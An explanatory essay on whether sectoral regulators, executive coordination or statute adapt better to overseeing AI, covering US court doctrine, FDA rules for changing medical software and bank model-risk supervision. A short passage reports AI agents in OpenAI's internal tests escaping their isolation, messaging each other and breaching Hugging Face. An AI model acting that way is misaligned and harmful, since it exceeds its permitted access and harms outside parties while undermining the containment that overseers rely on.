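# Sectoral regulators, executive coordination and statute: which adapts better to overseeing AI

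## The question, the three kinds of arrangement, and how to judge adaptation

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through sectoral regulators, coordination by the core executive, and statute. A sectoral regulator is a public body with legal powers over one field, such as medicines, banking or aviation. The core executive consists of the president or prime minister, their staff and the coordinating departments, which together direct and coordinate the rest of government. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, as distinct from a regulator's rule or an executive order. When existing rules did not foresee a new technology, a government can leave the response to its regulators, run it from the centre, or legislate. Which of these adapts better is an old question in public administration. It matters especially for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI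 models at a given time and the companies that develop them, because those models change faster than most rules do.

### Three routes of change

The three arrangements overlap, because a legislature creates a regulator by statute and the regulator may then answer to the executive. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. Congress created it in 1914 and let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling ended a 90-year-old protection for members of certain independent agencies, as CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*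 reported. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the old precedent survives only as an exception for agencies that exercise no part of the executive power. An American regulator with its own statute and staff may therefore be carrying out the president's policy. It is more useful to compare who has to act to change each arrangement, and in what legal form, than to compare types of body.

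A regulator has four main tools. It can publish guidance on how it interprets or applies the law, which is quick to change and usually not binding. It can make binding rules through rulemaking, a formal procedure that normally includes public comment. It can exempt a product from an old requirement that does not fit it. And it can bring an enforcement case under an existing prohibition. Guidance and enforcement need no new rule, so they tend to come first. By mid-2023, without waiting for an AI statute, the FTC had issued an advisory on voice-cloning scams, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had warned that AI hiring tools could break discrimination law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, describes both in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

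The core executive works mainly through executive orders and coordinating bodies. An executive order is a president's instruction to the departments. It takes effect without a vote, and the next president can revoke it in the same way. It can tell a department how to use its existing powers, but it cannot create powers over private companies that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted. A coordinating body, such as a committee of several agencies, can decide which regulator oversees a product and stop regulators from issuing contradictory rules, though companies usually have no duties to it. Presidents can also apply an existing power, such as export control, directly to a company. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that legal scholars call this "presidential regulation".

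Only the legislature can create a new duty, penalty or regulator where no earlier law provides for one. Legislation also gives opponents the most chances to stop a proposal. Legislators soften that rigidity by delegating power, which lets an executive body or regulator fill in or update details without a new law. Two statutes of the same age can therefore adapt very differently. If a statute lists the products it covers, adding a new one takes an amendment, unless the statute lets a regulator revise the list by rule.

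### How far courts let old law stretch

Much of a regulator's speed comes from interpreting existing laws to cover new technologies. Sometimes the wording of a law doesn't support that interpretation, and the regulator is sued.

For forty years US courts made the stretching easier. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to review an agency's reading of its statute in two steps. The judge first asked whether Congress had addressed the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have reached alone. An agency could later change its reading and claim the same deference.

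The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute no longer binds judges. The case concerned a fisheries rule, but the holding covers federal agencies generally. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies act and how courts review them, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that many ambiguities are accidents rather than grants of power, and that judges, not agencies, have the special competence to resolve them. Judges may still learn from an agency's interpretation, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

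The decision left in place earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. Where Congress has expressly delegated discretion, the agency still makes the policy choice, while judges determine the limits of the delegation and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that *Chevron* was never the basis for such express delegations. It mattered only where a court disagreed with an agency's reading but found it reasonable. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016.

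Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the loss much larger. She argued that Congress cannot write complete statutes, and that some gaps appear years later over issues it could not have anticipated. One of her examples was whether an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein" under the Public Health Service Act. She said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has scientists who can think about that question, but she did not know many judges who would feel confident answering it. Roll Call reported that at oral argument she also cited AI among the difficult issues that Congress may prefer to leave to agencies, since legislators can hardly see a week ahead. In her dissent, quoted in The New Republic, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" Brookings' *As technology races forward* adds that in major cases "the courts" means, in practice, nine justices.

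Her worry applies most strongly to a regulator that has only an old, general statute and wants to interpret it to cover a new technology. That regulator must now persuade a judge that its reading is the best one, and once the judge has settled the meaning, the regulator has little room to revise it when the technology changes. A regulator with express power to define terms or set standards has lost much less discretion. How well AI oversight can adapt in the United States therefore depends heavily on how Congress words its delegations. British and European regulators work under different rules of judicial review.

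### Change without replacement

Political scientists have named several ways that institutions change without being formally replaced. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) builds on Thelen's earlier work with Wolfgang Streeck in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). Layering adds new rules beside the old ones. Conversion turns existing rules to a new purpose. Drift occurs when the rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) made drift central to its account of American social policy, in which the main programmes survived attempts to cut them but covered less and less of the risk that families faced.

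US privacy law, as Ramzanali and Lenhart tell its history, supplies an example of each.

- Layering: Congress never passed a general privacy law for companies. It added narrow ones, such as the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which limited federal agencies' access to bank records, and the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which followed a reporter's discovery of a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals.
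- Conversion: from the mid-1990s the FTC took its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices and applied it to companies' handling of personal data.
- Drift: the Privacy Act of 1974 covered only federal agencies, which had been the main worry when government was building the large databases. Once the internet became commercial, companies gathered the data, and a law with the same words protected people against a smaller part of the problem.

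Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change to expect, based on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and how much discretion officials have in applying the existing rules. Weak blocking power and wide discretion favour conversion. Strong blocking power favours drift where discretion is wide, and layering where it is narrow. Congress gives opponents many chances to block change, and *Loper Bright* has narrowed agencies' freedom to reinterpret old statutes. On this theory, the United States should see fewer bold reinterpretations and more small laws added beside the old ones. This is at most a tendency, since a single crisis can quickly produce a new majority in Congress.

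These distinctions help separate real adaptation from apparent adaptation. When an agency announces that its 1914 statute applies to AI, it may have converted the statute, or it may have published a document that doesn't change what companies do. Drift is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone making a decision.

### Five tests

An arrangement has adapted when it does tolerably well on five tests. Few do well on all of them.

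| Test | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long after the technology's arrival can an authority apply a rule to it? | The first usable rule fits systems that developers have already retired |
| Reach | Do the rules cover the companies, and the stage of their work, from which the risk comes? | The risk arises outside everybody's remit |
| Legal force | Can the authority compel a company to act and penalise a refusal? | Compliance depends on goodwill |
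| Expertise | Can the authority's own people judge the technology? | The authority has to take the developer's word |
| Durability | Does the arrangement survive a change of government, a lawsuit and the next version of the technology? | One election or one ruling undoes it |

The tests conflict, since guidance is quick to issue but weak, while a statute usually has force but takes years to pass. Durability needs particular care because it is a bad sign when a rule stays on the books for decades while drift makes it ineffective.

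In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all US federal agencies for possible models for AI regulation. They measured expertise by the share of staff with a doctorate, and enforcement by the largest fines since 2000 against companies now in the S&P 500 share index. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was at the 100th percentile for enforcement and the 73rd for expertise, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the 48th for enforcement and the 88th for expertise. The Environmental Protection Agency was unusual in scoring above the 95th on both. The researchers warn against treating the scores as a definitive ranking. The expertise measure is also crude, because a doctorate in toxicology, for example, does not qualify someone to examine a language model. They had no separate expertise score for the FDA or the Federal Aviation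 Administration.

Speed allows a simpler measure. Let *L* be the response lag, the time from a technology's arrival to a rule that is in force and that an authority can apply to it. Let *D* be the time in which AI capability doubles. Then

n = L / D

is the number of doublings that pass before the rule arrives, and capability has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2ⁿ.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, provides a value for *D*. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A lag of one year then gives n = 365 / 89, or about 4.1 doublings, so the horizon grows roughly seventeenfold before the rule is in place. The result depends on the starting point. Counted from 2023,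 METR's doubling time is 131 days, which gives 2.8 doublings and a factor of about seven.

The growth factor means little for long lags. Four years at 89 days per doubling implies a factor above 80,000, and nobody has evidence for a trend that steady. The number of doublings is still useful for comparing arrangements, but time horizons are becoming harder to measure. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it had then tested, Claude Mythos Preview, already had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean doubled danger, since the tasks come mostly from software work.

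Measuring lag can also mislead, because when an old law already applies to AI, the lag is close to zero and the arrangement looks perfect. Lina Khan often said as chair of the FTC that existing laws contain no exemption for AI. She was right about fraud and discrimination, which are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. But it doesn't follow that a law against deceptive selling covers how a company trains a model. A short lag therefore means little until one has checked the law's reach.

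### Who should do it: three positions

Those who want existing regulators to go first argue that AI is used in many ways, each with its own risks. NDTV's *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law*, an analysis the broadcaster published as India's government prepared an AI law, gives three examples: a misread X-ray endangers a life, a bad credit assessment costs money, and an error in court may deprive somebody of their liberty. The Reserve Bank of India knows more about credit assessment than the drafters of a central AI statute could. The same reasoning applies to the Federal Aviation Administration, which already has authority over AI in aircraft. The analysis also argues that technology moves faster than legislation, so a law that defined every model or capability would soon be out of date. A law that tried to cover everything would need so many delegated rules and technical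 standards that it would become another layer of overlapping duties.

The position is less opposed to legislation than its title implies. The analysis rejects a single rulebook for all uses, but it recommends a central law that sets common principles and allocates responsibilities, with sectoral regulators that classify high-risk uses, require audits and impose sanctions.

Advocates of a new expert agency think the old regulators are the wrong starting point. Wheeler, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, argues that existing statutes come from the industrial economy and that separate decisions by separate agencies do not add up to a national policy. He accepts that old law can deal with old abuses such as scams. For the rest he wants a body with AI at the centre of its remit, and he cares as much about how it works as whether it exists. The agency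 would identify a problem, publish its analysis and set a deadline. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct. The agency would approve the code or edit it line by line, then enforce it, while an advisory group tracked the results and flagged new problems, which would restart the process. He is wary of licences because he expects them to protect the companies that already dominate. His precedents are industry bodies under a public regulator, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). An AI counterpart to FINRA has since been proposed separately.

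Ramzanali and Lenhart reach a similar conclusion by analogy with "technical debt", the programmers' term for hasty code that makes every later change harder. They say a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws that suit the new technology. In Mahoney and Thelen's vocabulary, this is a complaint about decades of conversion and layering. AI runs on data, cloud computing and app stores that Congress never properly regulated, so a law for a handful of frontier developers would leave most of the debt in place. They want Congress to set up an agency that enforces safety testing and transparency, encourages competition and protects data.

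The weakness of this position is that Congress has not created the agency, so its response lag is open-ended. Wheeler made his case in 2023, the year two senators introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission. Three years later, Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote that there was still no coherent regime. *Trump v. Slaughter* also weakens the case, because a president could now dismiss the heads of a new enforcement agency at will. *Loper Bright* strengthens it, because an agency would be on firmer ground in court under a new statute with express delegations than under a hundred-year-old one.

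A third group would keep the sectoral regulators and add a central body. Many of its members responded when NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, called for comments ahead of its 2024 report on AI accountability. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, proposed what it called a hybrid, in which sectoral regulators deal with immediate harms in the sectors they know and a centralised AI regulator can adapt with the technology and see the whole field. Google DeepMind described a hub and spokes, with a standards agency at the hub guiding the regulators. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago went further and asked for a "meta-agency" that would write baseline safety rules and lend its experts to other agencies.

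NTIA concluded that agencies would probably need more capacity and possibly more authority, and that a body with cross-sectoral capacity might give them technical and legal support. Its reasons were that some sectoral bodies lack the expertise to set accountability measures for AI, and that some risks come from the underlying models rather than from any one sector's use of them.

The comments all use the word "hub" but differ on how much power it should have. A hub that issues guidance is a coordinating body that regulators can ignore, while one that writes binding rules for developers is effectively a new regulator and needs a statute. All three positions are closer than they first appear, since hardly anyone wants to take medical devices away from the medical regulator. They differ over who, if anyone, should have authority over a general-purpose model before someone puts it to a particular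 use.

### Why frontier AI is a hard case

That question became a practical one in July 2026. OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking skills using AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

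The breach resulted from a developer's own testing, before any product had reached a regulated sector, and it harmed an outside company that had no part in the test. A medical regulator has authority only when a medical device is involved, and a bank supervisor only when a bank is. This case involved neither, so even a quick, expert sectoral regulator with strong powers could still have had no grounds to act.

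## Health: FDA rules for medical software that changes after approval

A sectoral regulator has a better chance of adapting to AI within its own field. The FDA has authorised medical devices that use AI since 1995, and nobody can legally sell a moderate- or high-risk device without going through it. But the FDA judges a device as it is at the time of review, and the developer may want to change the software a month later. The FDA has worked on this problem since 2017, first with its existing powers and then with new ones from Congress.

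### Three routes to the market

Congress created the present scheme in 1976, sorting devices into three classes by risk. The class largely determines what a manufacturer must prove before selling. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out three routes:

- 510(k) notification, the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, in intended use, technology and test performance.
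- De Novo classification, for a device of low or moderate risk that is new in kind and so has no predicate.
- Premarket approval, for high-risk devices. The manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

Nearly all AI devices take the first route, 510(k). In mid-2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list, of which 1,195 (96%) had taken that route. By 4 September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

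Under all three routes, the FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay much the same. A manufacturer generally has to file again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, but a model that reads scans may get worse when a hospital buys new scanners and better when its developer retrains it on more patients, so the developer has good reason to keep changing it. Retraining also alters many of the model's internal values at once, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether its mistakes have shifted to another group of patients. The FDA therefore has grounds to review each retrained version. But if every retraining requires a new submission, manufacturers will retrain less often, and patients will get the older and possibly worse version.

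### Pre-Cert: appraising the company

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, on the theory that a company with sound engineering practices will usually make sound software. The FDA planned to appraise the company, review its individual products more lightly, and then monitor how those products performed in use. During the pilot, however, every device still went through ordinary review, and staff compared the result with a mock application built around the appraisal.

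The final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), puts most of the blame on the law. An agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more parties for the same information, so the FDA enrolled nine companies. It could not make those nine share anything they were not already legally required to provide. It also had to run the pilot through the De Novo route, which few products use. An opinion piece, Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, traces that restriction to a 2018 letter in which Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith told the agency that it was exceeding its powers. Under De Novo, any special conditions the FDA set for a precertified company's device would also have applied to every later equivalent device, including those from companies that nobody had appraised.

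Some of the problems were not legal. The FDA began the appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support a decision. It collected 250 indicators and metrics of company performance, from complaints to security, but struggled to turn them into a repeatable method. Most importantly, FDA staff found that appraising the company could not replace reviewing clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

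In September 2022 the agency ended the pilot, declared the approach impractical under its existing powers and called for new legislation. Al-Faruque (2022) recounts in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that at least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority. A new statute would have removed the limits on enrolment and information but not the clinical problem, because a well-run company can still produce a model that misses tumours. The same caution applies to any scheme for frontier AI that inspects a developer's safety procedures but not the model itself.

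### Approving the change in advance

A second idea, the predetermined change control plan, fared better. The FDA described it in a 2019 discussion paper. The manufacturer describes its planned changes in the original application, along with the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without seeking approval again.

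Congress authorised predetermined change control plans on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes up little more than a page of the U.S. Code and covers every type of device, with or without AI. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes. If it was cleared through 510(k), it must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

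Under one clause, another manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each new device could be one percentage point less accurate than the last and still count as equivalent, the tenth in the chain could be nine points worse than the first.

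The Federal Register (2024) announced FDA's final guidance on 4 December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, individually and together. In a webinar, FDA officials described the kinds of change they had in mind (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025). A manufacturer might retrain the model to perform better on the same type of data, accept the same signal from another make of scanner, or add a claim about a subgroup of the patients already covered. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

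The reform was slow. The statute came more than five years after the first pilot, and the final guidance took almost two more. The reform has since proved flexible, because Congress gave the FDA an express power and left the technical content to the agency, which could reissue its guidance in 2025 without another vote in Congress. An express power like this also remains legally secure after *Loper Bright*.

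### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a model that flags suspected bleeding on CT scans of adults' heads. The FDA clears the device with a plan that lets the company retrain it on new scans of adults. The company must test each retrained version on 1,000 scans kept out of the training data, 400 with bleeding and 600 without. The numbers in this example are invented, but the structure follows the guidance.

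The plan sets two limits. Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the model catches, and specificity is the share of clear scans that it correctly leaves unflagged. Because 1,000 scans are only a sample, the limits apply to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which for an observed share *p* among *n* scans is roughly

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The lower end must be at least 90% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity.

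| Version | Bleeds caught, of 400 | Sensitivity (lower end) | Clear scans left unflagged, of 600 | Specificity (lower end) | Release under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 380 | 95.0% (92.9%) | 534 | 89.0% (86.5%) | Yes |
| Second retraining | 384 | 96.0% (94.1%) | 516 | 86.0% (83.2%) | No |

The company can release the first version after recording the change and telling users about it. The second version catches four more bleeds but raises 84 false alarms instead of 66, so its specificity falls below the minimum. The company must improve it or go back to the FDA.

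If the company wants to sell the model for use on children, it needs a new submission however well the model scores, because the FDA cleared it only for adults. A version that recommends surgery also needs a new submission, because its intended use has changed. The plan could include a claim about adults over 80, because they belong to the original population.

The test set is the weak point, because a company that trains twenty versions and releases whichever one passes may release one that passed by luck. A good protocol therefore specifies who can see the test scans and when the company must replace them.

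Paulsen and colleagues devised a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows faster processing as long as accuracy does not fall. A retrained version that runs 20% faster with equivalent accuracy therefore needs no submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug does.

### What happens after release

Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA has authorised change plans through all three routes. It is harder to establish how many manufacturers use them, because the public list of devices has no column for change plans.

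Evidence on how devices perform in hospitals is thinner still. A 510(k) applicant has to show equivalence to an older product, which is a less demanding test than showing that patients do better. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for methods of measuring how AI devices perform in use, thirty years after it authorised the first one. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had recommended in 2024 that the agency specify what changes to its powers it needed for AI devices. In its funding law for fiscal 2026, Congress then ordered the FDA to report within 90 days on whether it needed new powers to monitor these devices after deployment. The Congressional Research Service notes that some in the field think the present powers are enough, since the FDA can already exempt some moderate-risk device types from premarket notification. But these exemptions reduce review before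 sale and don't improve monitoring afterwards.

Staffing is a further constraint. In March 2025 the FDA's parent department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees, but that the cuts would spare device reviewers and inspectors. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices grew by 367 entries between mid-2025 and September 2026, compared with 253 authorisations in all of 2024. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the FDA adds some devices late, but they do not suggest that reviews have stalled. They do not measure how thorough the reviews were. The cuts may be affecting guidance more. An FDA agenda put the final version of its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life on the "B-list", its second tier of priorities. The agency has meanwhile introduced AI tools to shorten scientific review, according to *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices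 quietly grows* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Industry fees help pay for FDA reviews, giving the agency resources it might not otherwise have. But the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that this gives the fee-paying companies leverage over their own regulator. An AI regulator overseeing a handful of very rich companies would face a more severe version of the same problem.

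### Generative AI strains the scheme again

Change plans suit a model with one job but work badly for generative models, which produce text or images in answer to open-ended requests. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In 2026 the agency did give "breakthrough" status, which speeds development and review but does not permit sale, to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI and to two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read.

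On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about such devices. It proposes grading risk by two factors, which Covington (2026) summarises as what the software does, from informing a user to acting on its own, and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The proposed review before sale is modelled on the training of doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning and then watch the doctor practise, rather than testing every possible case. Similarly, a device would first take benchmark tests and then undergo a clinical check.

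This is a sensible response, since nobody can test a model on every question a patient might type. But the comparison with doctors is limited. When a doctor passes an examination, examiners can infer a good deal about the doctor's other abilities, because they have long experience of which kinds of knowledge people tend to have together. A language model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easier one, so a sample of its answers is weaker evidence of how it will answer other questions.

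The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency would then rely less on review before sale, its strongest power, and more on oversight after sale, one of its weakest. AI Now Institute researchers found that the FDA is much less able to act, and has a much weaker record of acting successfully, once a product is on the market.

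Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under existing law. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, but the monitoring ideas may need new powers. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. If so, the FDA faces the same legal obstacle it met with Pre-Cert. The agency has received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that formal guidance is the goal, but the discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to anything.

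The FDA's authority over software is also limited to products that meet the legal definition of a device, which depends on their intended medical purpose. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including wellness apps and some tools that advise doctors and let them independently review the basis for the advice. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms.

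Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has approached the same uncertainties through a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies and the regulator work out what evidence a new kind of product needs. Its AI Airlock opened in 2024 with a small group of products, some built on large language models. The participants examined false statements in generated text, ways to explain a model's output to clinicians, and how to detect declining performance after installation. The pilot produced findings and recommendations but no binding rule. Like Pre-Cert, the Airlock relies on a few volunteers. It carries less legal risk because participating products get no easier route to market, but for the same reason it changes nothing for other companies until the MHRA or ministers act on the findings.

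### An "FDA for AI"?

Many people have proposed the FDA as a model for overseeing AI in general. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime for large-scale deployment. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned that such licensing would lead to technological stagnation.

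Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defines approval regulation in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an essay he labels preliminary. The regulator requires a company to experiment on a product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Under this definition, a licence without mandatory experiments is only an entry barrier.

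Carpenter argues that this arrangement works for medicines because several conditions hold. The regulator can say what the product is and which company answers for it. It can see that development and experiments are taking place, and can read the results. It also knows roughly what might go wrong, and can attach probabilities to it. The last condition has a mathematical form. If A₁, A₂ and so on are separate harms, no two of which can occur together, then the probability that any of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities:

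P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …

A drug reviewer can start adding up a drug's possible harms because medicine has spent a century or more listing them. Reviewers know to look for liver damage, for instance, and have standard ways to measure it. The list of harms for frontier AI is incomplete, so adding up the known ones gives no upper limit on the total.

The product is also hard to define, because developers can cheaply adapt a large model into many variants and a regulator must decide which of them count as new. Counting them all would spread its reviewers too thin to catch the dangerous one, but counting only a few might let a dangerous variant escape review. Carpenter considers the reply that AI testing resembles bank stress tests, which do not depend on thousands of identical units. He grants that this eases the statistical problem, but he knows of no financial regulator that requires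 a stress test before a product can be released. He is more hopeful about the structure of the industry, because if frontier models stay so expensive that only a few companies can build them, a regulator can at least identify whom to watch.

The AI Now Institute defends requiring approval before sale because it gives companies a strong incentive to produce evidence, whereas a rich company can treat a later fine as a cost of doing business. The requirement also produces knowledge. Drug companies learned how their products worked largely because the FDA required them to find out. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks the approach transfers best to particular applications of AI. For the underlying models, it sees "potentially intractable challenges" because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance, and it suggests that the regulation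 of systemic risk in finance may be a better guide.

Experience with medical software supports that division. A change control plan works because the FDA knows what the device is for and can define what counts as worse performance. A frontier model has no single intended use. Regulators could set limits for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, but a model that tested within those limits could still be unsafe in other uses.

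A separate objection is that AI can cause harm before release, as happened in July 2026 when Hugging Face was breached during OpenAI's internal tests. A regulator that waits for an application to sell would have been too late to prevent the breach. FDA practice offers a partial answer, because its control over drugs starts well before sale. A drug under study in the United States must have official investigational status. An equivalent for AI would require permission for the riskiest internal tests as well as for release. It would also depend on detecting undeclared tests and containing declared ones, since an AI agent with internet access can harm people outside the experiment, whereas a drug trial mostly endangers its volunteers.

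Makers of generative AI devices often build on another company's model, and in its August 2026 paper the FDA asks how it should divide responsibility when the manufacturer does not control that model (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). One option in the paper is a master file, a confidential dossier that a supplier submits to the FDA so that device makers can rely on it without seeing its contents. That would give a sectoral regulator some view of a frontier model, but filing is voluntary, and a developer with little interest in medical sales could decline.

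## Finance: bank supervision of models and the proposal for an AI version of FINRA

American bank supervisors check year after year how a bank chooses, tests and monitors its models, but they rarely approve a model before the bank uses it. A bank can normally start using a new model for loan decisions without filing anything, whereas a company with software that reads medical scans must go to the FDA first. Three federal agencies share the work: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Like the FDA in its Pre-Cert pilot, bank supervisors judge the company more than the product. But their examiners can demand records and question staff without the bank's consent, which the FDA could not do with companies in its pilot.

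### Model risk management

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Here, a model is a method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger of loss or bad decisions when the estimate is wrong or someone uses a sound model for a job it doesn't suit.

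The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main parts of the older approach:

- Inventory: the bank keeps a record of the models it is using or developing, with enough detail to judge the risk of each one and of all of them together. Several models that share one faulty data source can fail at the same time.
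- Validation: before first use, in most cases, reviewers check whether the design makes sense and how reliable the model is. They also compare its outputs with what later happens.
- Effective challenge: objective experts criticise the model throughout its life. They need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.
- Continuing monitoring: the bank watches for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less accurate.

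How closely a bank should examine a model depends on how much of its business relies on the model and what the model is used for. For example, a model that sets the bank's reserves deserves more scrutiny than one that sorts its mail.

An invented example shows how validation works. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, which is 200 loans. If each borrower's default were independent of the others, the standard deviation would be

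√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

and 260 defaults would lie more than four standard deviations above the prediction. That looks like a broken model. But defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so 260 may also mean a sound model in a bad year. The arithmetic can't settle which it is. Someone has to know the model's assumptions well enough to argue about them, and the guidance on effective challenge exists for that reason.

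In 2011 the supervisors expected some separation between the people who built a model and those who validated it. They loosened this expectation in 2026, writing that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff, although they still want challengers to have "sufficient independence".

### Generative AI falls outside the guidance

Machine learning fitted this scheme fairly well. A lender's model may be too complicated to explain in full, but it still produces a probability of default, which reviewers can compare with the loans that went bad. Where theory is little help, the current guidance accepts measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (ABA Banking Journal, 2021) reported that the agencies had asked banks how they used AI and whether they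 needed the rules clarified. Five years later, the agencies confirmed that the principles of model risk management apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

Generative models fit poorly into bank supervision of models. If a bank uses a language model to answer questions about mortgages, the output is text, which the bank can't check against default rates a year later. The model may also answer the same question differently the next day. The bank probably rents the model from a developer that doesn't share the code or training data and can update the model at any time. An AI agent adds a further difficulty because it can also move money.

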